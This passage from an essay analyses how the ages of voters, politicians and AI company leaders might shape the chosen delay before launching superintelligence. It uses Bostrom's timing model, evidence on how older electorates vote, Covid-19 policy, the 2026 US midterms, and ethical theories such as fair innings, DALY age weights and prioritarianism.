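For example, suppose a launch today has a 50% risk of catastrophe, which falls by 5% a year. At real death rates, and with 1,400 years of life after a success, the best delay is about 35 years for a 20-year-old, 15 for a 54-year-old and 1 for an 80-year-old. If these three people vote, the 54-year-old's choice of 15 years wins, because the 20-year-old also prefers it to 1 year and the 80-year-old also prefers it to 35.

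The next table gives new calculations for the same 50% risk, using Bostrom's delay formula first with a constant chance of dying and then with real death rates. Remaining lifespans and the delays at real death rates are approximate.

| Person who decides | Age | Years left | Optimal delay, constant hazard | Optimal delay, real death rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with 40 years left | 41 | 40 | 9 years | 22 years |
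| Median American adult | 48 | 34 | 7 years | 18 years |
| Typical midterm voter | 54 | 29 | 5 years | 15 years |
| Median House member | 57 | 26 | 3 years | 13 years |
| Median senator | 65 | 20 | 6 months | 9 years |
| An 80-year-old president | 80 | 9 | none | 1 year |

Under the constant hazard, the optimal delay is 8.8 years for a decision-maker with 40 years left to live and 4.7 years for one with 29. The gap is smaller if safety work goes faster. When the risk falls by 10% a year, the delays are 9.4 and 6.9 years. On the same formula, both would launch immediately if the risk started at 20% and fell by 5% a year.

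The size of the medical benefit again matters more than age. If success added only 20 years of life, even the voter with 29 years left to live would want to wait about 22 years under the constant hazard.

All these results assume that people vote only for whatever would most extend their own lives. If a 54-year-old voted for what was best for a 20-year-old daughter, the preferred delay at real death rates would rise from 15 years to 35. That 20-year increase is almost three times the 7-year reduction from having a 54-year-old decide instead of a 41-year-old.

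Polls show no consistent tendency for older people to want faster AI, so there is little reason to assume selfish voting. If the delay voters prefer doesn't fall with age, the voter of median age will not usually have the median preference, and an older electorate won't necessarily choose an earlier launch. The model also assumes a separate vote on AI, whereas real elections combine it with many other issues.

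### Do older electorates invest less in the future?

Public spending on schools is a useful test because older voters pay taxes towards it but few have children at school. In *Demographic Structure and the Political Economy of Public Education* (1997), the economist James Poterba studied American states from 1960 to 1990 and found that they spent less per child as the share of older residents rose. The reduction was larger when the older residents and the schoolchildren were mostly from different racial groups.

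Those results suggest that older people may be less willing to pay for young people they don't identify with. With AI, too, their concern for their own grandchildren might not extend to other people's.

Studies of smaller areas found weaker effects. Helen Ladd and Sheila Murray compared American counties in a 2001 paper and found that the share of older people had no clear effect on school spending. In the same year, Amy Harris, William Evans and Robert Schwab studied school districts, which raise much of the money, and found only a modest reduction. The studies are hard to compare because older people who dislike paying for schools may move to districts with lower school taxes.

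How long older people have lived in a place also seems to matter. Michael Berkman and Eric Plutzer found in 2004 that longstanding older residents were associated with higher school spending, and older people who had recently moved in with lower spending. Long-term residents may feel loyal to local schools, and they may also have a financial motive, since good schools can raise the value of their homes.

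Older voters may support investment in the young because they care about them or because they benefit themselves, for example through higher house prices. Slowing AI down offers older people no obvious financial benefit of this kind. If they supported a long delay, it would mainly have to be out of concern for others or fear that an early launch would shorten their own lives.

Referendums are closer to the median-voter model because people vote on one question at a time. In *The Generation Gap in Direct Democracy* (2022), Gabriel Ahlfeldt, Wolfgang Maennig and Steffen Mueller used surveys taken after more than 300 Swiss referendums over four decades and found that older voters tended to take more conservative positions.

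Ahlfeldt and colleagues then separated the effect of age from that of birth year. The tendency remained, so it was not only due to older voters belonging to more conservative generations. They concluded that people's expected benefits explained it better than a growing attachment to the status quo. This is the best evidence that voters' choices change as they age in ways that fit their own interests.

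Older and younger people can vote very differently when a referendum concerns money for one age group. In March 2024, Swiss voters approved an extra monthly pension payment each year. In a survey by the media group Tamedia, more than three-quarters of voters aged 65 and over supported it, compared with fewer than half of those under 35. The gain for pensioners was certain and would arrive within three years. A cure that AI might produce is much less certain, so older voters may give it far less weight.

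Climate policy is closer to AI in one respect, because people pay now to reduce a danger that will mostly affect those who live longest. Mark Andor, Christoph Schmidt and Stephan Sommer surveyed German households and reported in 2018 that older people were less concerned about climate change and less likely to support subsidies for renewable energy or public spending on the environment, which is consistent with narrow self-interest.

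Concern about climate change doesn't have to fall as people age. Taciano Milfont and colleagues followed more than 56,000 New Zealanders from 2009 to 2018. Younger people were more likely to believe that climate change was real and caused by humans, but belief rose at about the same rate in every age group. New information or a change in the public mood seems to have influenced people far more than getting nine years older.

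These studies make it plausible that age affects voting, especially when the benefit is clear and personal, but they do not show whether older voters would favor faster or slower AI development. Conservative voters often oppose rapid change, so the older Swiss voters might reject a fast launch out of caution, even if their life expectancy gave them a reason to support it.

### Covid-19, when caution mostly protected the old

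The Covid-19 pandemic divided risks and burdens by age more sharply than AI probably would. In a 2020 analysis, Andrew Levin and colleagues estimated that the virus killed about 0.01% of infected 25-year-olds and 15% of infected 85-year-olds. Multiplied by remaining life expectancy, these rates imply that an infection shortened life by an average of about two days at age 25 and about a year at age 85.

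Young people bore more of the economic cost of avoiding Covid-19 infection. In the United States, unemployment rose from 8.4% in spring 2019 to 24.4% in spring 2020 among workers aged 16 to 24, and from 2.8% to 11.3% among those aged 25 and over, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Children and students also lost months of ordinary schooling.

With AI, the positions would be reversed, because caution would mainly protect the young and its main cost would fall on the old.

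Andrew Glover, Jonathan Heathcote, Dirk Krueger and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull modelled the conflict over Covid in *Health versus Wealth*, first released in 2020. Their model includes retired people and two kinds of younger worker. Some of these workers produce necessities such as food and health care, while others work in businesses that the government can close, such as restaurants and hotels. The virus spreads at work, in shops, at home and in hospitals.

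In this model, a shutdown slows infections, but workers in the closed businesses lose their incomes. The government can support them by taxing people who still have work, but raising and transferring that money also has a cost. Retired people prefer deep, long shutdowns because they face the greatest danger and have no wages to lose. Young workers whose employers would have to close prefer much milder ones.

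Glover and colleagues then calculated the best policy for a government that gave everyone's well-being equal weight. It was a compromise between these preferences, with a milder shutdown when compensating the losers was expensive. They judged the American shutdown of mid-April 2020 too extensive but thought a partial one should continue for months. When a vaccine was close, people in the model, especially the old, would accept deeper and longer shutdowns.

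Most American states ordered residents to stay at home in spring 2020, and schools closed across the country. Sweden was less strict and kept schools open for children under 16. Congress sent most households cheques and increased unemployment benefits, which made up for part of the income younger workers lost. When vaccines arrived, most rich countries offered them to older people first.

In a later paper, Glover and colleagues compared vaccinating the old first with vaccinating young workers first. Giving the old priority saved more lives but slowed the economic recovery, and it was the better policy when everyone's well-being counted equally.

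These decisions don't prove that governments gave in to older voters, because protecting the people most likely to die would have been reasonable even if nobody over 65 could vote. If governments acted because older people had more political power, they might also risk young lives by speeding up AI to bring treatments sooner. If they acted to prevent deaths, they might delay AI to avoid a catastrophe, though they would also have to count the people who died waiting for treatments.

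Behaviour during the pandemic did not closely follow self-interest either. Jean-François Daoust studied surveys from 27 countries in spring 2020 and found that elderly people, despite being at much higher risk, were no more willing to isolate themselves than people in their fifties and sixties. Many young people accepted restrictions that mainly protected others.

Much of the caution during the Covid-19 pandemic was also voluntary. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone records to compare American businesses in neighbouring areas with different rules. Customer visits fell by about 60%, but legal orders accounted for only about 7 percentage points of that. Collective decisions matter much more for AI, because a worried 80-year-old could stay at home whatever the government decided, while a worried 20-year-old cannot avoid the consequences of a superintelligence that someone else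 builds.

Jones uses the pandemic to suggest what people might pay to avoid an AI catastrophe. Covid killed 1.3 million Americans, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP while reducing economic activity to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He also cites his earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, which found that avoiding a 0.44% risk would have been worth 28% of GDP.

Jones warns that the comparison has many limits. The pandemic was fairly short, and there is little reason to think that a 4% loss was the ideal amount. His figures also average over all ages, so they can't show how much young people would have given up purely to protect themselves. A government could replace some of the wages a young waiter lost in the pandemic, but it can't compensate an 80-year-old who dies waiting for a treatment that slower AI has delayed. The closest substitute for compensation would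 be to speed up medicine in other ways during the delay.

### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

The November 2026 elections were the first in the United States in which AI was a prominent issue. Democrats won control of Congress by wide margins, but there is little sign that AI was the main reason. In a June survey of voters by Echelon Insights (2026), 1% named AI as the biggest issue facing the country and 4% ranked it first or second, compared with 46% for the cost of living.

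*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were not the most crucial issue. Both can be true, because a voter can treat data centres as a major factor while caring more about prices.

Large majorities opposed having a data centre in their own community. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republican voters also opposed one and still voted mainly for their party. For many of them, other loyalties evidently mattered more. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) similarly concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

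Those local measures show more clearly what voters wanted. Gage reports that 40 of 41 measures on data centres went against the industry. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that they included temporary halts and outright bans. Edgewater in Florida wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry in Ohio put financial and operating limits on large data centres that seek tax breaks.

Even these votes were about land, electricity bills and noise as well as AI. A resident could oppose a nearby data centre but be happy with one in another state. The communities that voted were also not a random sample, since people are most likely to organise a ballot measure where a project has already angered them.

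Candidates responded to the public mood. Merchant quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken hard-line positions on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

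Political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the elections. Gage attributes $27.9 million of this to groups that favour rapid development and $44.4 million to groups that want more safety rules or oppose the industry. The anti-industry groups tried to defeat 11 candidates, all of whom lost. The large national swing towards Democrats makes it hard to tell how much the money contributed.

Young voters strongly favored Democrats, though estimates of the margin vary. *The Gen Z Midterm Vote and What It Means* (Deckman, 2026) cites early exit polls in which voters aged 18 to 29 chose Democrats over Republicans by 73% to 25%, a lead of 48 percentage points. The lead is 46 points in CIRCLE's *The Youth Vote in 2026* (2026) and 35 in Fortune. Deckman expects better figures in spring 2027, when Pew Research Center will check survey answers against official voting records.

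This lead is weak evidence about views on AI. Young voters already favoured Democrats by 72% to 23% in 2018, before chatbots were in wide use. Deckman points to disappointment with Donald Trump, especially among young men, and to opposition to the war with Iran, which Fortune lists among young voters' top three issues. Age groups also differ in other ways that affect their votes. In the exit polls, 44% of voters under 30 were people of colour, compared with 16% of those over 65.

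The Ohio Senate race comes closest to showing how voters of different ages responded to AI in an election. According to CBS News (2026), the Democrat Sherrod Brown led by a wide margin among younger voters, and people who opposed data centres in their community also voted for him. The published results don't show whether young voters chose him because of data centres. Brown, at 73, was 14 years older than the Republican he defeated, so young voters did not simply prefer the younger candidate.

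Voters who cared most about the speed of AI had no obvious party to support. In July, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy (Pew Research Center, 2026). An 80-year-old who wanted faster medical AI and a 20-year-old who wanted a long delay would both have struggled to express their preferences by voting for Congress.

### Who controls the pace of AI

Voters can influence AI through the laws their representatives pass, but companies and investors make most of the immediate decisions. Revell (2026) reports in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that analysts still expected strong AI spending in 2027 after the Democratic victory. Trump can also veto any federal bill, and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

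Local opposition may have a larger effect than federal law in the short term. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. AI itself would slow by less than that, because companies could build elsewhere, use their existing computers more efficiently or wait for the bans to end. Elon Musk responded to the results by saying data centres in space were looking appealing.

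Bostrom notes that taxes on data centres, limits on chip exports and laws that make it harder to dismiss workers would probably slow AI a little, even if governments adopted them for other reasons. Voters may therefore affect when superintelligence arrives without considering it. For example, a pensioner who votes against a data centre because of its noise could unknowingly help delay a cure.

He thinks that technical difficulty and competition for investment largely determine how soon anyone can build superintelligence. Company leaders and governments may have more choice about whether to pause once a system is ready. The leading company could use a pause for safety work, but only until a competitor caught up, and he estimates that the current lead is a few months at most.

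Even a three-month pause could be valuable if safety work is fastest when researchers have the finished system. It would reduce a 50% risk to about 37% if the risk was falling by 70% a year, but only to 49% if it was falling by 5% a year. An 80-year-old has little more than a 1% chance of dying in three months, so at the faster rate both old and young would gain from the pause.

Longer delays would require governments to act, and one country's voters can't control what companies do in another. Bostrom warns that a national pause might move development to less cooperative countries or into military programmes. If the United States and China were almost level in AI development, he thinks neither could easily pause alone, though they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspect each other's data centres. The age of American voters would then matter only to the extent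 that it influenced such an agreement.

The people who run the leading companies are much younger than most senior politicians. Sam Altman of OpenAI is 41, Amodei of Anthropic is 43 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is 50. At real death rates, the optimal delay for someone their age in the timing model is about 17 to 22 years if the risk today is 50% and falls by 5% a year, or 9 to 15 years if it starts at 20%.

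None of their companies is planning to wait that long. Their leaders may believe that the risk is lower, that safety work will go faster or that a competitor would launch first anyway. Bostrom adds that some people may want to speed up superintelligence for profit, influence or glory. Age and life expectancy therefore seem poor guides to how the people with the most direct control will behave.

Competition could also prevent the opposite problem, in which decision-makers who are neither old nor ill keep postponing the launch. Bostrom worries more about this when a single company or international body has broad control over timing, because no rival could force it to decide.

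A new calculation shows that such delays could last decades. If a 45-year-old chose one launch date for their own benefit, with a 50% risk that fell by 5% a year, the best delay would be about 20 years. By then they would be 65 and have more reason to hurry. But if a new 45-year-old took over every year and also considered only their own chance of dying soon, the launch would not happen for almost 50 years, when the risk had fallen to about 4% and most of today's middle-aged people had died.

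The result depends on each decision-maker ignoring what their successors will do. Someone who expected the next person to postpone the launch again might launch earlier, or try to fix the date in law. Older decision-makers would also shorten the wait. If a new 65-year-old took over each year, the launch would come after about 19 years, when the risk had fallen to 19%.

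## Ethical arguments about age: fair innings and extra weight for the young

If launching superintelligence early would help old people but harm young people, anyone deciding for both has to judge how much each person's gain or loss should count. Philosophers and health economists have argued for decades about a similar problem in medicine, where two patients may need the same organ or hospital bed.

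Suppose a launch has a 30% chance of killing everyone at once and otherwise adds 20 years to every life. Without it, a 25-year-old can expect to live another 57 years and an 80-year-old another 9. The 57-year figure is slightly higher than 2024 US death rates imply because medicine will probably keep improving. The 70% chance of 20 extra years adds 14 years to each person's life expectancy. The 30% chance of immediate death subtracts 17.1 years from the 25-year-old's and 2.7 from the 80-year-old's. Overall, the 25-year-old's life expectancy falls by 3.1 years and the 80-year-old's rises by 11.3.

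Someone who simply added up years would launch, because doing so raises the total by 8.2 years. In hospitals, counting years usually disadvantages older patients because they have fewer years to gain from treatment, and *QALYs and ageism* (2000) explains that critics call it ageist for this reason. Here it favours the 80-year-old, because both people would gain the same 20 years and the older one has fewer years to lose.

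The total also depends on how many people are of each age. With four 25-year-olds for every 80-year-old, the total would become a loss of 1.1 years.

### Giving every wish to live equal weight

In *The Value of Life*, the philosopher John Harris (1985) sets out what he calls the anti-ageist argument, which opposes counting years at all. People don't normally know how long they have left, so a 17-year-old and a 70-year-old who both want to go on living value the same thing, the rest of their lives. Cutting either life short is therefore the same injustice.

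He imagines a fire in a lecture theatre full of students aged 17 to 55, where rescuers can save only some of them. He thinks it would be invidious to save the youngest first. Choosing by life expectancy can also make one misfortune lead to another. If a woman with terminal cancer who knew she had six months to live were hurt in an accident, she would then learn that rescuers were leaving her to die for that reason.

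If every wish to live counts equally, a launch should be judged by how many people get to go on living. In the earlier case, where a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, waiting ten years instead of launching immediately raises a 20-year-old's chance of living to see a success by about as much as it lowers an 80-year-old's. The anti-ageist argument therefore gives almost no reason to prefer either date, and even a small extra weight for the younger person would favour waiting.

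Harris admits that the argument has awkward results. Suppose a health service can afford either a drug that gives 120,000 cancer patients one more month each or a drug that gives 1,000 patients ten more years each. Most people would choose the second, so they must think it matters how much longer each patient lives. But if the first drug helped 121,000 patients, anyone who counted only total years would have to choose it, because it would add slightly more. Counting years could also mean letting two 45-year-olds die to save one 15-year-old, which he finds just as hard to accept.

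### A fair share of life

Harris limits the anti-ageist argument with the fair innings argument, named after a turn at batting in cricket. On this view, it is an injustice to die before reaching a reasonable age, such as 70. People who reach that age have had their share of life, and any further years are a bonus that society may withhold when necessary to help others get that far.

It is difficult to say what age should count as a fair innings. A 30-year-old competing with a 40-year-old for a kidney machine could say that the older patient has already had a fairer share. If that is a good argument, a younger person can always use it against an older one, and the threshold falls towards zero.

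One reply compares life to running a mile. If most people need seven minutes to finish, allowing someone four minutes is no fairer than allowing three, because neither is long enough. Similarly, if a full life takes 70 years, someone who lives to 40 may be no closer to a fair share than someone who lives to 30. Harris thinks this is only partly right, because people value the distance they have covered as well as finishing.

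His compromise is to give equal weight to everyone's wish to live unless one person has clearly had a full life and the other clearly has not. In that case, both would suffer an injustice by dying, but only the younger would also miss a fair innings. Chance should therefore decide between a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old, but choosing a 25-year-old over an 80-year-old is about as clear as such cases get.

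The economist Alan Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, treated a fair innings as something to measure. He judged people by their whole lifetime instead of their present state, counting both the number and quality of their years. He concluded that fairness requires more discrimination against the elderly than efficiency alone would. In a passage quoted in *One and done?*, he asked for "self-restraint by us elderly", especially those who had enjoyed good health.

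Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, objects that fairness over a lifetime can't justify giving all old patients low priority, because some have had much worse lives than others, partly through injustices of race, class, gender and disability. He sees a stronger case for giving priority to children, since anyone who dies in childhood is undoubtedly among the worst off. On this view, an 80-year-old who has been poor and ill for decades may have a stronger claim to an early launch than one who has been healthy and wealthy.

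Few health authorities adopted fair innings when planning for intensive care shortages during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to *Systemising triage*, Australian and New Zealand intensive care doctors used it only to choose between patients with similar clinical priority, and official bodies in Belgium and Spain rejected it. Members of the public who took part in *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* also strongly rejected fair innings throughout their discussions, partly because they thought older people's lives mattered just as much.

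### Planning for a whole life

The philosopher Norman Daniels avoids setting young people against old people by asking how one person would spread medical care across their own life. A prudent planner would put more life-saving treatment into the early years, to improve the chance of reaching the later ones. Because everyone passes through each age, a rule that favours 25-year-olds over 80-year-olds can still treat every person alike over a lifetime, unlike a rule that favours one sex or race.

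In *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels' Just health*, Brauer (2008) explains that Daniels separates fairness between age groups from fairness between birth cohorts. People of different ages may be treated differently, but each cohort should get roughly the same return over its lifetime for what it puts in. Brauer argues that the two problems are more closely connected than Daniels first thought.

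Daniels's main defence of age rules, that everyone takes a turn at each age, doesn't apply to the launch of superintelligence. If prudent planners could take the gamble in the example once in their lives, they would refuse it at 25 and accept it at 80. Young and old would have no quarrel if each generation could do this separately. But the launch happens only once, when one cohort is 25 and another is 80. Delaying it would protect today's young people and leave them time to benefit later, while many of today's old people would die without ever having had the same opportunity.

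A planner who did not know their own age, and had an equal chance of being the 25-year-old or the 80-year-old, would accept the launch because they would gain 4.1 years on average.

*Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) proposes another whole-life approach, the "complete lives" system. It combines five principles: helping the youngest first, considering how much each patient would benefit, saving the most lives, drawing lots between similar patients and, in public health emergencies, favouring people who can help save others. The system gives the highest priority to people aged about 15 to 40.

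Persad and colleagues give infants lower priority than adolescents, although infants have had the least life. They argue that an adolescent has received years of education and care, and has formed plans that need a full life to carry out. They would treat rich and poor adolescents alike, because every adolescent should have received that investment. Two critics, Kerstein and Bognar, wanted to treat the sickest first. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) later replied in *Standing By Our Principles* that the two proposals differed less than they seemed to.

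The complete lives system favours young people who probably won't live a full life without help. Most healthy 25-year-olds don't need that help, since about seven in ten will reach 75 at 2024 US death rates. The system therefore gives much more reason to avoid endangering them with an early launch than to hurry treatments to them.

### Counting some years for less

Researchers once built a preference for young adults into the main measure of the world's ill health. The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, adds the years people lose by dying early to the healthy life they lose through illness and disability. From the 1990s, the Global Burden of Disease project multiplied each lost year by a weight that depended on the person's age:

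weight at age x = 0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x)

A year of life counted as 0 at birth, 0.68 at age 5, a peak of 1.52 at age 25, and 0.54 at age 80. The designers argued that the well-being of some age groups was "instrumental in making society flourish", partly because young and middle-aged adults support children and old people.

Persad and colleagues object that the same reasoning would justify counting a high earner's year for more than an unemployed person's. They think a year of life is equally valuable to anyone and that the case for favouring the young should rest on fairness. The Global Burden of Disease team dropped the weights from its 2010 study, published in 2012, and the World Health Organization then did the same. They wanted the DALY to measure only lost health, leaving judgements about whose health matters more to the people using the figures. Many critics had also objected to weighting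 years of life by age.

Applied to the launch example, the old DALY weights reverse the verdict. The 25-year-old's expected change becomes −12.4 weighted years and the 80-year-old's +3.1.

A simpler rule, closer to fair innings, counts every year up to 75 in full and later years for less. If w is the weight on a year after 75, the 25-year-old has 50 full years and 7 later ones without the launch, and 50 full years and 27 later ones after a success. The changes in weighted years are:

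- For the 25-year-old: 0.7 × (50 + 27w) − (50 + 7w) = −15 + 11.9w
- For the 80-year-old: 0.7 × 29w − 9w = 11.3w

| Weight on years after 75 | 25-year-old | 80-year-old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.1 | +11.3 | +8.2 |
| 0.75 | −6.1 | +8.5 | +2.4 |
| 0.65 | −7.3 | +7.3 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | −9.1 | +5.7 | −3.4 |
| 0.25 | −12.0 | +2.8 | −9.2 |
| 0 | −15.0 | 0 | −15.0 |

Someone who values a year after 75 at more than about 0.65 of an earlier year should favour this launch, and someone who values it at less should oppose it. A lower weight weakens the case for launching for the 25-year-old as well as the 80-year-old, because all the extra years that AI would give either of them come after 75.

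The weights also change how much risk is acceptable. If all years count equally, the total rises as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 38%. If years after 75 count a quarter as much, the limit is 16%.

Extra weight for a normal lifespan can decide the result when AI adds a few decades, but it has little effect when AI adds centuries, unless later years count for almost nothing. If success gave both people the 1,400 years in Bostrom's main case, the turning point would fall below 0.01. With a weight of just 0.02, even the 25-year-old would gain from a launch with a 30% risk.

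### Priority for people whose lives go worse

Fair innings is hard to fit into ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which adds up what people would pay. Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021) derive it from a more general principle in *Fair innings?*. They compare a utilitarian rule, which adds up everyone's lifetime well-being, with prioritarian rules, which give more weight to benefits for people whose lives as a whole go worse.

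In their model, a person has an age, an income at each age and a chance of surviving each year. The social value of risk reduction is the amount by which society's total improves for each unit of reduction in that person's risk of dying this year. The three rules calculate it as follows:

- Utilitarian: expected lifetime well-being if the person survives the year, minus lifetime well-being if they die now.
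- Ex ante prioritarian: the utilitarian value multiplied by g′(V), a weight that shrinks as the person's expected lifetime well-being, V, rises.
- Ex post prioritarian: the expected value of g(U) if the person survives, minus g(U) if they die now.

Here U is the lifetime well-being a person ends up with, and g is a curve that rises more and more slowly, so each extra unit of well-being adds less for someone who already has a lot. The ex ante rule gives priority to people with poor prospects, and the ex post rule gives priority to people whose lives turn out badly.

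Both prioritarian rules have a property that Adler and colleagues call Priority for the Young. If two people have the same incomes and survival chances at each age, and saving the younger would add at least as much expected well-being, then saving the younger ranks higher under both rules. Suppose a drug could give ten more years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. A utilitarian who values all years equally would be indifferent. Under the ex post rule, if g is a logarithm and each year counts as one unit of well-being, treating the 20-year-old is worth about three times as much as treating the 70-year-old.

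The value of a statistical life does not have this property, because it also depends on what people can afford.

Adler and colleagues then calculated values for five income levels, using US death rates and incomes. All three rules valued risk reduction less as people got older. When the worse off were given moderate priority, the prioritarian values hardly varied with income, which fits the common view that doctors should favour the young but not the rich. The value of a statistical life, by contrast, was generally more than 20 times as high for someone near the top of the income distribution as for someone near the bottom.

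Those calculations concern small changes in one person's risk, but the underlying rules can rank any policy, including a launch. In new calculations for the example, which again use a logarithm and value each year equally, the two prioritarian rules give opposite answers.

The ex ante rule favours the launch because the launch lowers the 25-year-old's expected age at death only from 82 to 78.9, while raising the 80-year-old's from 89 to 100.3. The ex post rule counts against it because there is a 30% chance that the younger person will die at 25. The launch changes the ex post score by −0.20 for the 25-year-old and +0.11 for the 80-year-old.

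Each rule has a known flaw. The ex post rule can reject a policy that improves everyone's prospects. If the risk of catastrophe were 25%, both people in the example would gain expected years, but the rule would still narrowly reject the launch. The ex ante rule can rank a lottery above a certain result even though it ranks every outcome of the lottery below that result. To settle the question, someone who wants to help the worse off therefore has to decide whether unequal chances or unequal lives matter more.

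### Who is worse off, the old or the young?

Bostrom argues that prioritarianism usually favours launching AI earlier, because many of the people it gives priority to, such as the poor and the sick, are also people he thinks should want AI sooner.

Bostrom argues that people in rich countries have more years left on average than people in poor countries, because their longer lives outweigh their greater age. He is responding to the idea that the poor would prefer a later launch because their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth can be over 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest, though the gap in average remaining years is smaller.

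Whether age itself makes someone worse off depends on how one measures a life. He considers four possibilities:

| What makes a person better off | Who gains weight | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years left | The old | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later |
| A longer life in total | Mostly older people in rich countries, in his view | Earlier |
| Reaching about 70, with little value in living longer | The young | Much later |

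He rejects counting only the years already lived. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and the only dose of a treatment would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to him that the 10-year-old should have the stronger claim just for having lived less. If anything, the 20-year-old's claim is stronger, because death is closer.

Counting total lifespan treats those two patients equally, since both will otherwise die at 30. But whether this measure favours the old in rich countries is less clear than Bostrom suggests. He reasons that young people will benefit from decades of medical progress, so people around 80 will have the shortest total lives if life expectancy keeps rising at recent rates.

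At present US death rates, however, older people can expect to live to a greater age than younger people, because they have already survived dangers that the young still face. A 20-year-old can expect to live to about 80, a 60-year-old to about 84 and an 80-year-old to about 89. For a 25-year-old to expect as long a life as the 80-year-old, medical progress would have to add more than nine years. That is possible, but gains in life expectancy in the longest-lived countries have slowed since 1990. If progress falls short, the total-years measure gives extra weight to the young and favours a later launch.

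A breakthrough in life extension that did not depend on superintelligence would strengthen Bostrom's case. Suppose people still alive in 30 years could then live to 200. Most of today's 25-year-olds would live long enough to benefit, but nearly all of today's 80-year-olds would die too soon. The old would then have much shorter lives in total than the young, so a prioritarian would give their interests more weight.

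### Whether a life is full at 70

The last of the four measures, the "full cup" view, treats a life as a cup that is full at about age 70. On this view, AI would do less good by extending lives, although it could still improve their quality. The young would count as worse off because they might never reach that point, and an early launch could make that more likely. The old would have little to lose either way. These considerations all make the best launch date later.

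Even if years after 75 had no value, some risk from AI could be worth taking for young people, because they may die before 75 without it. At 2024 death rates, a 25-year-old can expect to live about 46 of the 50 years up to 75. An AI launch that guaranteed all 50 years if it succeeded would therefore be worth up to about an 8% risk of immediate death.

Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with the troubles that usually come with it, such as pain, loneliness and failing health. He sees no reason why more years would stop being valuable to an 80-year-old if AI restored their youth and their friends lived on. He also cites the hospital patients aged 80 and over, most of whom would give up little time for better health.

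One possible reply is that a good extra year doesn't necessarily make a whole life better. MacLean's *Longevity* gives the example of a woman who enjoys a beach holiday every summer. She may look forward to the next one, but one more or less won't affect the value of a normal life. The same might be true of much that people would do with extra years after 75. But a holiday is a poor comparison for centuries of health, which would give people time for new careers, friendships and projects.

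A better reply is to accept that an 80-year-old's extra years could be wonderful and ask who should bear the risks taken to get them. Harris says that an old person's wish to live matters as much as anyone's, but that a young person who dies suffers an additional injustice. He doesn't claim that life loses its value at 70, so showing that later years would be good refutes the full cup argument but not the fair innings argument.

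Bostrom recognises this difference in a footnote. Fair innings is a comparison between people, so if living to 500 became normal, a fair share would presumably rise too. The full cup sets a fixed limit on how much life can benefit anyone.

### From scarce treatments to a gamble for everyone

Most of these rules assume that helping one patient means refusing another. Persad and colleagues designed theirs for treatments such as heart transplants and think it would be premature to apply it to health care as a whole. Adler's *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (2025) is broader but still deals with policies that reduce people's risk of death, whereas a launch would at first raise that risk for people of every age.

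Delaying AI would let some old people die who could have benefited from it, while launching it early might kill young people whom a later launch would have spared. The old people would die of disease, but a failed launch would kill people who were in no danger at the time. If killing is worse than failing to save, that is a reason for caution whatever the victims' ages, and it adds to the fair innings argument.

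Giving priority to the most urgent cases would favour older people. Persad and colleagues reject treating the sickest patients first when organs are permanently scarce, because saving someone who becomes sicker later would then mean depriving another patient. They accept that the rule makes more sense when a shortage is temporary. A delayed treatment for ageing is more like a temporary shortage, because most 25-year-olds will live to receive it and most 80-year-olds will not. The comparison is incomplete, though, because speeding up AI to get the treatment sooner could put everyone at risk, which treating an urgent patient first does not normally do.

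Extinction also changes Harris's argument about counting years. He points out that in a stable population, extending some people's lives adds nothing to the total years that humanity lives, because others are born to replace those who die. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be born to replace the dead. Someone who rejects life-years as a guide to hospital spending could therefore still count them as a reason to avoid extinction.

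The hardest problem for the fair innings argument is that a successful launch might change the length of a normal life. Harris accepts that what counts as a premature death may change as medicine improves. Before the launch, an 80-year-old has had a full share of life. But if everyone afterwards lived to 500, someone who died at 80 just before the launch would seem to have missed almost as much as someone who died at 25, and the argument would give little reason to favour the younger person.

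In the example, success adds only 20 years. If the age at which later years lose value also rises by 20 years, from 75 to 95, supporters of fair innings would oppose the launch only if they gave later years a weight below 0.44, rather than below 0.65. Which threshold is right depends on whether people can claim a share of a lifespan that nobody has yet had and that may never become possible. A claim to the ordinary lifespan seems stronger, because society can already provide it for most people and the launch would put it at risk.

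Harris would use fair innings only as a last resort, when nobody can find a way to postpone everyone's death. Before asking old people to give up an early launch for the sake of the young, a government that followed him would have to look for other ways to keep them alive during the wait, such as specialised medical AI and faster clinical trials.

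## Votes, courts and public bodies as protection for the young

A 10-year-old can't vote, but might live for 70 years with the result of an 80-year-old's vote for a candidate who wants faster AI. Philosophers have proposed several ways to protect young people from their elders' decisions. Governments have tried some of them, mostly because of worries about pensions, public debt and the climate.

### The case for special protection

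Just over a fifth of Americans are under 18 and cannot vote. People usually accept being outvoted because they had the same say as everyone else, but children have no say. In *Should Democracy Grow up?*, Lecce (2009) sees a tension, and perhaps a contradiction, between the main arguments for majority rule and denying the vote to anyone under about 18.

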